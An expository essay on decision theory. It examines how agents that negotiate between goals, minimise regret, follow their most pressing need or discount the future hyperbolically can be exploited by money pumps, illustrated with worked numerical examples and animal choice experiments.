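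Planners who use minimax regret can run into the same cycle. Anderson and Zachary construct an example with three plans and three scenarios. When only two plans are available at a time, a planner following the rule prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z.

Stake-like bids are still in use. Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, describe a simulated robot that must feed cats before they wander off. Each cat has its own policy, and the policies bid for control of the next few moves. A policy's control gain is the value it can achieve if it wins, minus the lowest value it would get if another policy won. To discourage exaggerated bids, the system penalises each policy in proportion to its bid.

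Shabadi and Mallik prove that when only the winner pays and the limit on bids is high enough, the policy with the largest control gain wins in any pure Nash equilibrium (a set of definite bids in which no policy could do better by changing only its own), provided that its lead over the next policy is greater than the penalty rate, which is below 1. If such a system were offered a swap of A for B, the control gains would be 3, 1 and 2, the same as the stakes. With the fee of 0.1, they would be 2.9, 1.1 and 2.1. The largest would then lead by 0.8, so the system would pay for the whole cycle if the penalty rate were below 0.8.

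In another version, losing bidders also pay, and the policy with the largest gain wins only some of the time. For the free swap of A for B, that policy would win with probability 1 − 2/(2 × 3), or 2/3, so an adversary would have to repeat some offers.

Even so, bidding by control gain can work very well when nobody is trying to exploit it. In the cat world, where the score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed, the version in which everyone pays scored 72.5, against 51.8 for the best single policy and −10.3 for W-learning with neural networks. But Shabadi and Mallik report a weakness with the same cause as the cycle. One urgent cat in a far corner can draw the robot away from a group of slightly less urgent cats in the opposite corner, because the group's losses count separately.

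### Why two goals are safe from single offers

With only two goals, no swap can have two losers whose losses need adding, and the cycle disappears. Suppose a swap changes the goals' scores by d₁ and d₂, fees included. If both goals gain, the agent accepts, and if both lose, it refuses. If goal 1 gains and goal 2 loses, then goal 1 has d₁ to lose from keeping the old outcome and goal 2 has −d₂ to lose from the swap. The agent accepts if

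d₁ > −d₂, which is the same as d₁ + d₂ > 0.

The same holds with the goals reversed, so the agent accepts a swap exactly when the swap raises the total of its scores. Because it behaves like an agent that adds up its scores, no series of single offers can pump it.

The proof extends to gambles if each goal's bid is its expected loss, because the sum of the expected scores equals the expected total score. So the coin-flip pump from the previous section fails against this agent, as it does against one that adds up its scores.

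The total depends on the scale of each goal's rewards. In his 1995 report, Humphrys left the stakes unscaled so that some goals, such as avoiding predators, could matter more than others. Rescaling a goal's rewards changes only that goal's weight in the total.

### A second offer reopens the pump

Some systems do have just two goals. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (2024) applies W-learning with neural networks to a computer system that must balance its response time against the cost of its configuration. But this system chooses among many configurations, and the proof covers only a choice between two options.

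Suppose the agent holds C = (5, 6), and the adversary offers it a choice between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 9), with a fee of 0.1 for either. A is best for feeding and B is best for drinking. C is a good compromise, but it isn't the best option for either goal, so it is not proposed. Drinking would lose 9 if the agent chose A, and feeding would lose 10 if it chose B, so feeding wins and the agent buys A.

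The adversary now withdraws B, which makes C the best option for drinking, and offers C back for another 0.1. Drinking would lose 5.9 if the agent kept A, while feeding would lose 5.1 if it went back to C, so drinking wins and the agent pays again. It ends up with (4.8, 5.8), when it could have kept (5, 6). Although the agent never takes B, the offer works because B replaces C as the best option for drinking, which keeps C out of the contest for one round.

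An agent that follows the compromise rule avoids this pump because it considers every option on the menu. No goal would lose more than 5 under C, so the agent refuses both offers. But the same trick works on the agent if C is (5, 4) and it starts with A. The table shows the largest loss that each option would cause, before fees.

| Menu | A = (10, 0) | B = (0, 9) | C = (5, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
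| A, B and C | 9 | 10 | 5 | C |
| A and C | 4 | not offered | 5 | A |

The agent therefore pays to switch from A to C while B is available, then pays to switch back once B is gone. At 0.1 per trade, it ends up with (9.8, −0.2) instead of (10, 0). An agent whose goals negotiate would have kept A throughout, so each version of the rule is vulnerable to a money pump that doesn't work on the other.

No ranking of A, B and C could produce both rows of the table. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the same point about a player who minimises regret and is indifferent between three of her four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. A description of such a player has to list what she would choose from each menu.

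With a better decoy, the adversary can exploit the compromise rule even when C is (5, 6). Anderson and Zachary prove that any plan that is strictly the cheapest in some scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new plan. For this agent, A qualifies because it is strictly the best option for feeding. Suppose the adversary offers A together with D = (16, −10), a feast a long way from water. The best available value for feeding is now 16, so C falls 11 short on feeding. A falls only 6 short on each goal, and D falls 16 short on drinking, so the agent buys A. After the adversary withdraws D, A still falls 6 short on drinking but C falls only 5 short on feeding, so the agent pays to go back to C.

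Only some extra options can serve as decoys. Under an axiom in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), if some old option is still at least tied for best in every state, adding new options doesn't change the choice unless the agent takes one of them. To exploit this agent, then, the adversary must offer something that beats every old option for at least one goal, and the agent must believe that the offer is real.

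Similar manipulation could happen in public planning. Anderson and Zachary report that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. In their example, which has three possible projects and three scenarios, the rule selects both X and Y when project Z is unavailable, but only Y when Z is available. A firm that wanted to block a rival's project X could therefore propose Z, knowing that nobody would build it.

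Options can also disappear without any adversary. Halpern and Leung imagine a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. In the following example, which fits their conditions, each pair gives the score for a hard exam and then for an easy one. Studying on both days is worth (5, 0), playing and then studying (2, 2), and playing on both days (1, 4). The largest regrets are 4, 3 and 4, so a student who minimizes the largest regret plans to play on the first day and study on the second. On the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible, so the student compares only (2, 2) with (1, 4), finds largest regrets of 2 and 1, and plays again.

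If the student still measured regret against the lost chance to study on both days, the regrets would be 3 for studying and 4 for playing, so the student would keep to the plan. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options in the comparison always prevents such reversals if the person learns nothing new in the meantime. In the pump with C = (5, 4), an agent that still compared its options with B would not pay to return to A.

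Another possible repair is to measure each loss from the median option instead of the best one. Anderson and Zachary's result about added plans doesn't hold for that rule, because one extreme option has less influence on the median. But the three-goal cycle remains, because with two options the median lies halfway between them, so every stake is half as large and the same goal wins.

Anderson and Zachary also show that few rules can repair the problem completely. They consider every rule that minimises some continuous function of the regrets that never falls when a regret rises. If there are at least three options, and the choice between two of them never depends on a third, the rule must be equivalent to minimising expected cost under some fixed set of probabilities. For an agent with several goals, that means adding up the scores with fixed weights.

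The proof adds a third option to a choice between two. When the new option becomes the best for one goal, it raises that goal's stake in each of the original options by the same amount. Two options that tie must still tie after any such shift. Together with continuity, this means the sets of equally good options must be flat and parallel, as they are for a weighted sum.

Savage later turned against minimax rules. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school and says that careful study of which procedures are admissible leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. The corresponding step for Humphrys's agent is to give its goals fixed weights. But then stakes would no longer protect a goal facing one heavy loss, like the goal that six others outvoted in his example from the previous section.

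## The most pressing need wins

So far, each outcome's score on each goal has stayed the same while the agent traded. With hunger and thirst, the scores change, because a jug of water matters much more before a drink than after one. If an agent follows its most pressing need, an adversary who can wait may buy its water at a very low price while it is hungry, then sell the water back at a high price once thirst is more pressing. To avoid this, the agent has to give some weight to needs that will return, even while another need is more pressing.

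### How a need takes over

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, traditionally held that an animal's movements express only one behaviour system at a time. Humphrys, in *Towards self-organising action selection*, adopts this view for his robots and gives the example of an animal that has to feed and keep itself clean. Hunger has three levels and so does dirt, and each goal bids more as its own level rises. In an animal that feeds eagerly and rarely stops to clean itself, the bids might run in this order:

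feeding when very hungry > feeding when hungry > cleaning when very dirty > feeding when not hungry > cleaning when dirty > cleaning when clean

This animal cleans itself only when it is very dirty and not hungry at all. If it is very dirty and starts to eat, its hunger falls until cleaning wins. It would be hard to explain why the animal ever cleans itself if its design ranked whole activities, with feeding always above cleaning. Bruce Blumberg had argued that models of action selection need fatigue, so that a switch becomes more likely the longer an activity goes on. Humphrys replies that a change in an internal sense such as hunger may be enough to cause the switch.

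Real animals follow the rule only loosely. Richman and colleagues found that when the mice were both hungry and thirsty, their previous choice predicted their next one better than how hungry and thirsty they were. Even when the other need was greater, the mice generally repeated their last choice more than 80% of the time. An agent that followed the rule strictly would be easier to exploit, because anyone who knew when it had last eaten and drunk could work out what it wanted.

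### When the trade is fair

A change of need can make sensible choices look like a cycle. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her inconsistent, because her state changes between choices.

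Selling water when full and buying it when thirsty can be just as sensible. Suppose an agent has one drink and no food. It is hungry today, and tomorrow it will be thirsty but will find a meal. A trader gives it a meal for its drink today, then a drink for its meal tomorrow, and charges a small fee each time. The trader ends up with the same goods as before, plus the fees. The agent has in effect paid to borrow a meal, and it has satisfied both needs. Without the trader, it would have gone hungry today and had a spare meal tomorrow.

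We can tell this apart from exploitation by comparing the needs the agent meets over the whole period with those it would have met without trading. A high price alone doesn't prove exploitation. If an agent has no water and only one trader sells it, paying a great deal may still be the right choice.

### Two meals and two drinks

Now suppose the agent will be hungry in periods 1 and 3 and thirsty in periods 2 and 4. One meal or drink satisfies the need for one period, so the agent's two meals and two drinks are exactly enough. The adversary makes an offer at the start of each of the first two periods.

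| Period | Ruling need | Trade | Then consumes | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hunger | two drinks for 0.1 of a meal | one meal | 1.1 meals |
| 2 | thirst | 1.1 meals for one drink | one drink | nothing |
| 3 | hunger | nothing to trade | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | thirst | nothing to trade | nothing | nothing |

The agent meets two needs instead of four, and the adversary gains a meal and a drink. Each trade looked good to the agent because it valued only what met its most pressing need. While that need is hunger, drinks score 0, so a tenth of a meal is pure gain, and the agent would have accepted a hundredth. Meals likewise score 0 while the most pressing need is thirst.

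The agent's needs did change, but that doesn't justify the trades. It had one meal and one drink instead of two of each. It did worse on both goals, so the trades were bad for it however hunger is weighted against thirst.

An agent that plans for all four periods refuses the first offer. If it accepted, it would have 2.1 meals and no drinks. It could then eat in periods 1 and 3 and stay thirsty, or eat once and buy one drink. Either way it would meet only two needs, whereas it can meet all four by keeping its goods. Unlike the dean's candidate, who had to know which offers were coming in order to escape, this agent only has to know its own needs, unless it expects to find cheap water later.

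The agent doesn't have to give those needs much weight, either. Suppose the needs of each period count for only a tenth as much as those of the period before. The two drinks are then worth 0.1 + 0.001 of a meal eaten now, which is just more than the adversary offers for them. But a slightly better offer would succeed, so such a small weight protects the agent only from very bad offers.

### If hunger plans only for hunger

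An agent might plan ahead but still count only the need that rules at the moment. In period 1, it would consider its meals in periods 1 and 3 and ignore its thirst. If it also assumed that hunger would keep ruling, the kind of assumption under which Humphrys's goals learn their Q-values, it would sell both drinks, because 2.1 meals are better than 2. It would then lose the second meal in period 2, when thirst took over, so planning would not have helped it even to satisfy its hunger.

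The result changes if the agent understands that it must stay alive to eat. Suppose it dies if it goes without a drink in a thirsty period or without a meal in a hungry one. The agent now keeps one drink in period 1, because it must survive period 2 to eat in period 3. The other drink is useful only in period 4, after the last meal, so the agent trades it for a scrap of food and meets three of its four needs.

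If hunger and thirst alternate forever, even an animal that plans only for hunger would keep its drinks, because it has to stay alive for the next meal. But this doesn't protect needs that aren't vital. If being dirty never stops an animal from eating, an animal that plans only for meals will trade away its soap for a crumb of food.

A goal can also depend on another goal without any planning. In one of Humphrys's simulations of a robot that carries food home, the food goal can't receive its main reward again until the robot has dropped its load at the nest, but the food goal has no information about where the nest is. It therefore does better when the nest goal takes control at the right time. Humphrys found this arrangement by searching automatically for good combinations of rewards.

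### Can animals provide for a need they don't feel?

Psychologists use the Bischof-Köhler test to find out whether an animal can act for a future need that differs from its present one. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with eight scrub-jays, birds that store food. The jays learned that one room always provided breakfast and another did not. During this stage they had only powdered food, which they couldn't store. One evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them whole pieces of food. Although they weren't hungry, the jays stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

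According to *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, jays in other experiments preferred to store a particular food where it would be missing. But researchers disagree about whether the birds foresee what they will want. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis object that scrub-jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

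The jays' sense of when they will need the food is also unclear. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays*, the birds waited between 7 minutes and 49 hours to recover their food and showed no preference for shorter delays. They may have valued the food equally after any of these delays, or not represented the delay at all. An animal like this could keep a useful reserve without planning which need it will serve, but a habit of storing food wouldn't necessarily stop it from accepting a bad trade.

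### Starlings that looked inconsistent

An observer who sees only an animal's choices can mistake a changing need for an inconsistent ranking. Several experiments had found that adding an inferior option, or decoy, changed how animals chose between two better ones. This looks like the menu effect that makes a minimax-regret agent exploitable. But researchers can tell people what each option offers, whereas animals have to learn by trying the options, and each trial feeds them. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that the food was changing the choices.

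They trained starlings to peck coloured keys that delivered food after a delay. Each delivery was followed by a pause of 60 seconds.

| Option | Units of food | Delay | Units per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 s | 4.3 |
| Quick meal | 2 | 4 s | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.9 |

The two decoys give the same amount of food per second of delay, half as much as the two main options. Once the pause is included, however, the slow decoy supplies four times as much food as the small one, so a bird that trains with the slow decoy is less hungry.

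In the first experiment on preferences, ten birds chose between the large meal and the quick one with no decoy present. The researchers gave them as much free food as one decoy or the other would have supplied. The birds preferred the large meal more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.008), so hunger alone could shift their choices.

Twelve other birds then trained with the decoys. In one group of six, the researchers let the decoys affect how much the birds ate. These birds tended to prefer the large meal more strongly when they trained with the small decoy (p = 0.06), and the preference grew faster during each session (p = 0.006). For the other six, the researchers topped up the food until both decoys led to the same intake, and these birds showed no significant difference in preference (p = 0.677).

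Within each training condition, a decoy's presence at the moment of choice made no detectable difference in either group. But when Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared choices across conditions in the group without top-ups, the quick meal's share rose after a third option was added (p = 0.049). Someone who ignored the birds' hunger would have called this irrational.

With only six birds in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. The direction of the change is more convincing. Two psychological theories of decoys predict that the slow decoy should make the large meal more attractive, because the large meal supplies the same amount of food sooner, but the birds did the opposite. Their behaviour makes sense if extra food matters more to a hungrier bird, which therefore loses more by choosing the poorer option. An adversary could probably change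 these starlings' choices more effectively by feeding them than by adding a decoy.

The same explanation may cover some earlier results. Grey jays seemed irrational because their willingness to go deep into a tube for three raisins, instead of taking one nearer the entrance, depended on their earlier choices. But one group had already collected about 62 raisins and the other only 25, and the group with fewer raisins took the risk more often. Rufous hummingbirds preferred the richer of two flowers more strongly when a poorer third flower was available. If they visited the third flower about 20% of the time, they may have been hungrier than when they had only two. Schuck-Paim and colleagues call for further checks before anyone treats the hummingbirds' choices as irrational, and they don't claim that hunger explains every such case.

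Later experiments suggest that the most pressing need doesn't always win. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven starlings chose between two options with the same 10-second delay. In 69.7% of choices, they took the option that had ranked higher in its own training context. Their hunger at the moment of choice can't explain this, because they faced both options at once, but their hunger during training might have affected what they learned.

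Nematode worms give a clearer example of a cycle. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) found doses of three odours at which worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers traced the pattern to the worms' sensory neurons. By contrast, *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) found that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry. One monkey, Ada, showed several cycles among foods when she was full. But she faced each pair only twice, so some of these cycles may have arisen because she liked the foods about equally.

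### Cycles that help an animal survive

Even a cycle at a fixed level of hunger need not be a mistake. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer 2007) shows that a fitness-maximising strategy can produce one, because an option the animal doesn't choose now may be insurance against bad luck later. In the paper's model, as described in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit 2024), an animal trying to survive the winter chooses among three ways of foraging that offer the same food but differ in the chance of finding it and the risk from predators. The best strategy involves a cycle when the animal's energy reserves are neither high nor low.

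A smaller example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal must eat once within two days and can hide safely after eating. It can look for food in three places.

| Place | Eats that day | Stays hungry | Gets killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 80% | 5% | 15% |

Suppose only two places are open, and they stay open on both days. If the animal is still hungry on the second day, it goes wherever it is more likely to eat. Its chance of survival then depends on where it goes first.

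| Places open | Survival for each first choice | Goes first to |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65; B: 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.70 | B |
| B and C | B: 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.82; C: 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.84 | C |
| A and C | A: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86; C: 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.84 | A |

The animal chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. Place A is a good first choice when the alternative is C, because an animal that is unlucky at A can still go to C the next day. When the alternative is B, the fallback is worse and waiting is more dangerous.

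Food that is about to disappear or appear can have a similar effect. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal can choose in cycles while getting food at the highest possible rate, because the options it sees now are evidence of what will be available soon. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Since some houses take longer than others, the best one to buy depends on what else might come up for sale. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016) notes that in the 2014 model, irrelevant options matter only when options may be unavailable in the future.

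Veit uses such findings to answer the money-pump argument. He says one should judge a whole strategy, including its context and the number of repeated choices, rather than each choice alone. The agent with two meals and two drinks fails by that standard, since its strategy meets only half its needs. The foraging animal passes, but only while the places open and close as it expects. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) point out in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that a rule that works well where it evolved may do very badly in a new environment.

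An adversary who controlled the three places could create such an environment. If each place came with a promise that it alone would stay open for both days, the animal would rank C above B and B above A, and nobody could pump it. But suppose a naive animal starts at A and assumes that whichever two places are open will remain so. On the first morning, before it looks for food, the adversary opens B and lets it move there in exchange for one percentage point of its chance of survival. The adversary then closes A and offers C on the same terms, then closes B and offers A on the same terms. Each move seems worthwhile to the animal because even the smallest gain in the table is two points. Finally, the adversary closes C, leaving the animal at A with nowhere else to go and a chance of survival three points lower than if it had stayed there.

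## The nearest reward in time wins

As a reward approaches, an agent can come to prefer it to a larger one that comes later. An adversary can predict this change from the date alone, but might wait a long time for an agent to get thirsty. If the agent doesn't expect to change its mind, a trader can leave it with less on every day. The loss is small, and competition among traders would prevent it. An agent that cares only about the current day is safe from money pumps, but it can lose almost everything it has.

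### Why the ranking flips

Economists usually assume that people discount exponentially, which means that each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the same number δ, below 1. The goals of Humphrys's robot also discounted rewards this way. An exponential discounter never changes its mind just because time passes. Suppose it can have a reward worth X tomorrow or one worth Y the day after. Today it prefers X if δX > δ²Y. Tomorrow it will prefer X if X > δY, which is the same condition.

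Hyperbolic discounting divides the reward by a number that grows with the delay:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example in which k is 1 and the delay is in days. The agent can have a reward of 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday.

| Day of choice | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Prefers |
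|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 | 30/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

The extra day's wait cuts the value of a reward by a third when viewed from Monday, from 1/2 of its amount to 1/3, but by half when viewed from Tuesday. Since 30 is a little less than twice 16, it makes up for losing a third but not for losing half.

Most ways of discounting produce flips like this. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), the economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if a reward's weight depends only on how far in the future it is.

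In a simpler model, present bias, the agent gives full weight to rewards available now and multiplies the value of all later ones by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. Cheung (2024) describes a present-biased person as more impatient for the present than for any later period. If β is 1/2 and there is no other discounting, the agent values the two rewards at 8 and 15 on Monday, and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday, so it also switches from the second reward to the first.

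The economist David Laibson popularized present bias because it is easier to calculate with, but it doesn't explain some of the evidence. The psychiatrist George Ainslie reports that many people who chose $50 in one year over $100 in three years no longer did so when both payments were delayed by another three years. Present bias can't explain this reversal, because neither reward was immediate in either choice. Ainslie (2012) also points out in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that pigeons reverse their choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, so the pattern doesn't depend on human culture. But Ainslie (2015) notes that people did not show the pattern when experimenters paid them small sums during a single session, although they did with money paid over weeks, months or years.

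Both models are softened forms of winner-take-all selection. If each day is a goal, the nearest day gets extra weight but the others still count. On Tuesday, the agent in the table would wait for 33 on Wednesday, because 33/2 is more than 16. A strict winner-take-all agent would have β = 0 and take the 16 whatever Wednesday offered.

At any one moment, the agent ranks its options consistently. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that it therefore meets the economists' usual definition of rationality, even though it disagrees with its later self. But an adversary can exploit that disagreement to collect fees. Suppose the agent holds a claim to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday, the adversary offers to swap it for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 0.5. The agent accepts because on Monday it values the Wednesday claim at 10 and the Tuesday claim at only 8. On Tuesday, the adversary offers 16 at once in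 exchange for the Wednesday claim and another 0.5. The agent now values the Wednesday claim at 15, less than the 15.5 it would have after the fee, so it accepts again and ends up with its original 16 minus two fees. A foresighted agent would refuse on Monday because it would know it was going to swap back.

### Three days of food

In that pump, the adversary charges open fees. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the trader's profit is hidden in the terms of the trades. An agent has food for three days, and (3, 2, 1) means 3 units on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts it eats, it tries to maximise:

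- On day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- On day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- On day 3: ln c₃

The logarithm makes going from 1 unit to 2 matter as much as going from 2 to 4, so the agent prefers to spread its food out. The factor of ½ is its present bias. On day 1, it gives days 2 and 3 equal weight. Because the agent is naive, it expects to keep weighting them equally, but on day 2 it will count day 2 twice as much as day 3.

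To profit on day 1, a trader looks for the smallest package of food that the agent will accept in exchange for its own. Because day 1 has twice the weight of each later day, this package has the form (2x, x, x). The agent's day-1 formula gives packages the same ranking as c₁ × √(c₂c₃), which is 3√2 for the original food and 2x² for the new package. Setting these equal gives x ≈ 1.46, so the trader offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46).

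On day 2, after the agent has eaten 2.91 units, a trader repeats the calculation for the food that is left. The formula now ranks packages by c₂ × √c₃, so the remaining food scores 1.46 × √1.46, or about 1.76. The smallest package with the same score has the proportions (2y, y), where y is about 0.92.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original food | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
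| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

The agent ends up with less food on every day. Each trade leaves it exactly as satisfied as before by its standards at the time, and Laibson assumes that it accepts such trades. If each trade offered slightly more food, the agent would strictly prefer to accept.

The agent originally has twice as much food for day 2 as for day 3, which is the division it will want on day 2. On day 1, it prefers an even division, so it gives up some food to get one. On day 2, it gives up more to return to the two-to-one division. The traders gain about 0.17 units from the first change and 0.16 from the second.

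No one has to plan the whole scheme. In Laibson's model, the same two trades occur even if a different trader appears each day, makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and cares only about that day's profit.

### Why foresight protects this agent

A foresighted agent knows on day 1 that, when day 2 comes, it will want twice as much food that day as on day 3, and that it will accept a trade that gives it this division. If a trader offers it (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) for the three days, it sees that it will actually eat (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), so it refuses.

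The trader can't make a profit by changing the offer. Any package that the agent expects to keep must have the form (c₁, 2x, x). For the agent to like it as much as the original food, c₁ × √(2x²) must equal 3√2, so c₁ × x must equal 3. The package costs the trader c₁ + 3x, which is 6 if c₁ is 3 and x is 1, 6.5 if c₁ is 2 and x is 1.5, and 6.25 if c₁ is 4 and x is 0.75. The cheapest package is (3, 2, 1), which the agent already has.

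This agent has to foresee only that it will change its mind and that somebody will offer to rearrange its food. It doesn't need to know the exact terms of that second offer.

### Competing traders

Competition can protect even a naive agent. If many traders compete for its business, none can keep a margin, so the agent can exchange food on one day for the same amount on another. On day 1, it arranges its 6 units as (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2, it rearranges the remaining 3 units as (2, 1). After these two changes of plan, it has (3, 2, 1), the same as it had at the start.

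Laibson explains the difference with apples. Someone who mistakenly believes that eating an apple will save their life may value it at $10 million, but they can buy one at the ordinary price in a competitive market. If they believe that only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge them up to $10 million.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. When a competitive market is in equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. The theorem holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, so it covers both naive and foresighted agents. It also holds for any time-separable preferences. Preferences are time-separable when the value of a plan is a sum with one term for each date, so how much someone enjoys food on Tuesday can't depend on what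 they ate on Monday.

This last assumption excludes many of the hungry and thirsty animals in the previous section, because a drink matters less to an animal that has just had one. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, a consumer whose tastes change is generally vulnerable to money pumps, but a condition on her tastes other than time-separability can also protect her in a market.

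Trading must also be free. In an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that transaction costs make money pumps plausible again, but only for agents with mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. Suppose Laibson's three-day agent is naive and each trade costs 0.01 units of food, just enough to cover the traders' expenses. The agent still thinks both trades are worthwhile and ends up with about (2.995, 1.99, 0.995). It has less food on every day than it started with, although nobody has made a profit. A foresighted agent would not trade and would keep (3, 2, 1).

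The theorem weakens a common argument in economics. Some economists say that people with unusual preferences would lose their money and cease to matter, or that such preferences must be rare because people rarely make trades that impoverish them. But if competition prevents these trades, their absence is no evidence about anyone's preferences.

Competition doesn't guarantee that a naive customer gets a good deal, either. Laibson describes a bank that charges hidden fees. In a version with invented numbers, an account costs the bank $100 a year, half of the customers fail to foresee $50 in fees, and the other half avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort. Competition pushes the opening price down to $75, so the bank breaks even. The naive customers pay $125, while the others spend $85, including their effort. An honest bank that charged $100 with no fees could explain the trick to everyone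 and still attract nobody, because anyone who understood it would be better off staying with the first bank and avoiding the fees. This isn't a money pump, because the naive customers do get an account for their money, but they subsidize the other customers.

### Free trade can still do harm

Laibson also shows that fair prices can leave the agent worse off by the standards it holds on each day. Suppose it starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), which again adds up to 6. A naive agent trades this for (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1, then changes its mind on day 2 and ends up with (3, 2, 1).

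The agent eats more than it would have on day 1, the same on day 2 and less on day 3. The total has not changed, so nobody has pumped it. But each day's formula gives the new plan a lower value than the old one:

| Judged on | Ranks plans by | (2.5, 2, 1.5) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | c₁ × √(c₂c₃) | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Day 2 | c₂ × √c₃ | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Day 3 | c₃ | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Foresight doesn't help here. A foresighted agent would like to keep (2.5, 2, 1.5), but it knows that on day 2 it will divide its remaining 3.5 units two to one. If it refused to trade on day 1, it would end up with (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), which scores only 4.12 on its day-1 formula. The best it can do while the market stays open is to eat more on day 1 and end with (3, 2, 1).

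The agent would be better off if it couldn't trade on day 2. Pension plans impose a restriction of this kind. As Laibson observed in 1997, most of them effectively stop people from using their savings before retirement.

### Counting only today

A strict winner-take-all agent gives later days no weight. If it starts with (3, 2, 1), a trader can offer it 0.01 units today for all its food on days 2 and 3. The agent accepts and ends up with (3.01, 0, 0). The trader gains 2.99 units, about nine times as much as the traders took from Laibson's naive agent.

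Yet this is not a money pump, because the agent has slightly more on day 1 than it would have had without the trade. In fact, no series of offers can leave it with less on every day. It accepts a trade only if it gets more that day, so on the first day it trades, it always eats more than it would have otherwise. (If it also accepted trades that left today's food unchanged, a trader could take days 2 and 3 for nothing.)

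The pump in Laibson's example depends on the softer rule. On day 1, his agent cares how its food is divided between days 2 and 3, and it pays to change the division. The strict agent doesn't care, so a trader can't sell it a change on day 1 and then sell it the reverse on day 2. An agent that gave all three days equal weight would be safe too, because it would not change its mind. With these logarithmic preferences, a naive agent can be drained on every day at any β between 0 and 1, but not when β is exactly 0 or 1.

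The strict agent would go hungry even with foresight and competing traders. It can predict that it will have nothing to eat tomorrow, but this doesn't affect its choice. Competing traders would offer it a fair price, so it would end up with (6, 0, 0) instead of (3.01, 0, 0), but it would still go hungry for two days.

### The coat sold every spring

In *Derivation of “rational” economic behavior from hyperbolic discount curves*, Ainslie (1991) imagines a man who sells his skimobile to his neighbours for $500 each spring and buys it back for $1,000 each fall. The neighbours soon become richer than he is. This story about hyperbolic discounting and lost money is also not a simple pump.

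Suppose a winter coat is worth 120 to its owner when winter starts and nothing in summer, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and the delay in months. In spring, eight months before winter starts, the coat is worth only 120/9 to her, or about 13.3. A trader buys it then for 14 and sells it back to her at the start of winter for 100. She has the same coat and 86 less than she started with, and the trader can repeat this the next spring.

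But the owner also had 14 to spend for eight months. The trades amount to a loan of 14, secured by the coat, with a repayment of 100. The interest rate is terrible, about 28% a month. Still, in spring, a repayment of 100 due in eight months has a weight of only 100/9, or about 11.1. That is less than 14, so even a hyperbolic discounter who foresees the whole scheme will accept it.

An exponential discounter will also do this if it is impatient enough. Someone who multiplies value by 0.76 for each month of delay also cuts a reward to about a ninth of its value over eight months. This person would sell the coat for 14 and buy it back for 100 without ever changing their mind, because they are willing to pay a great deal to have money sooner. Their ranking of plans for how much they will have on each date is fixed, so the proof for fixed rankings applies and nobody can pump them.

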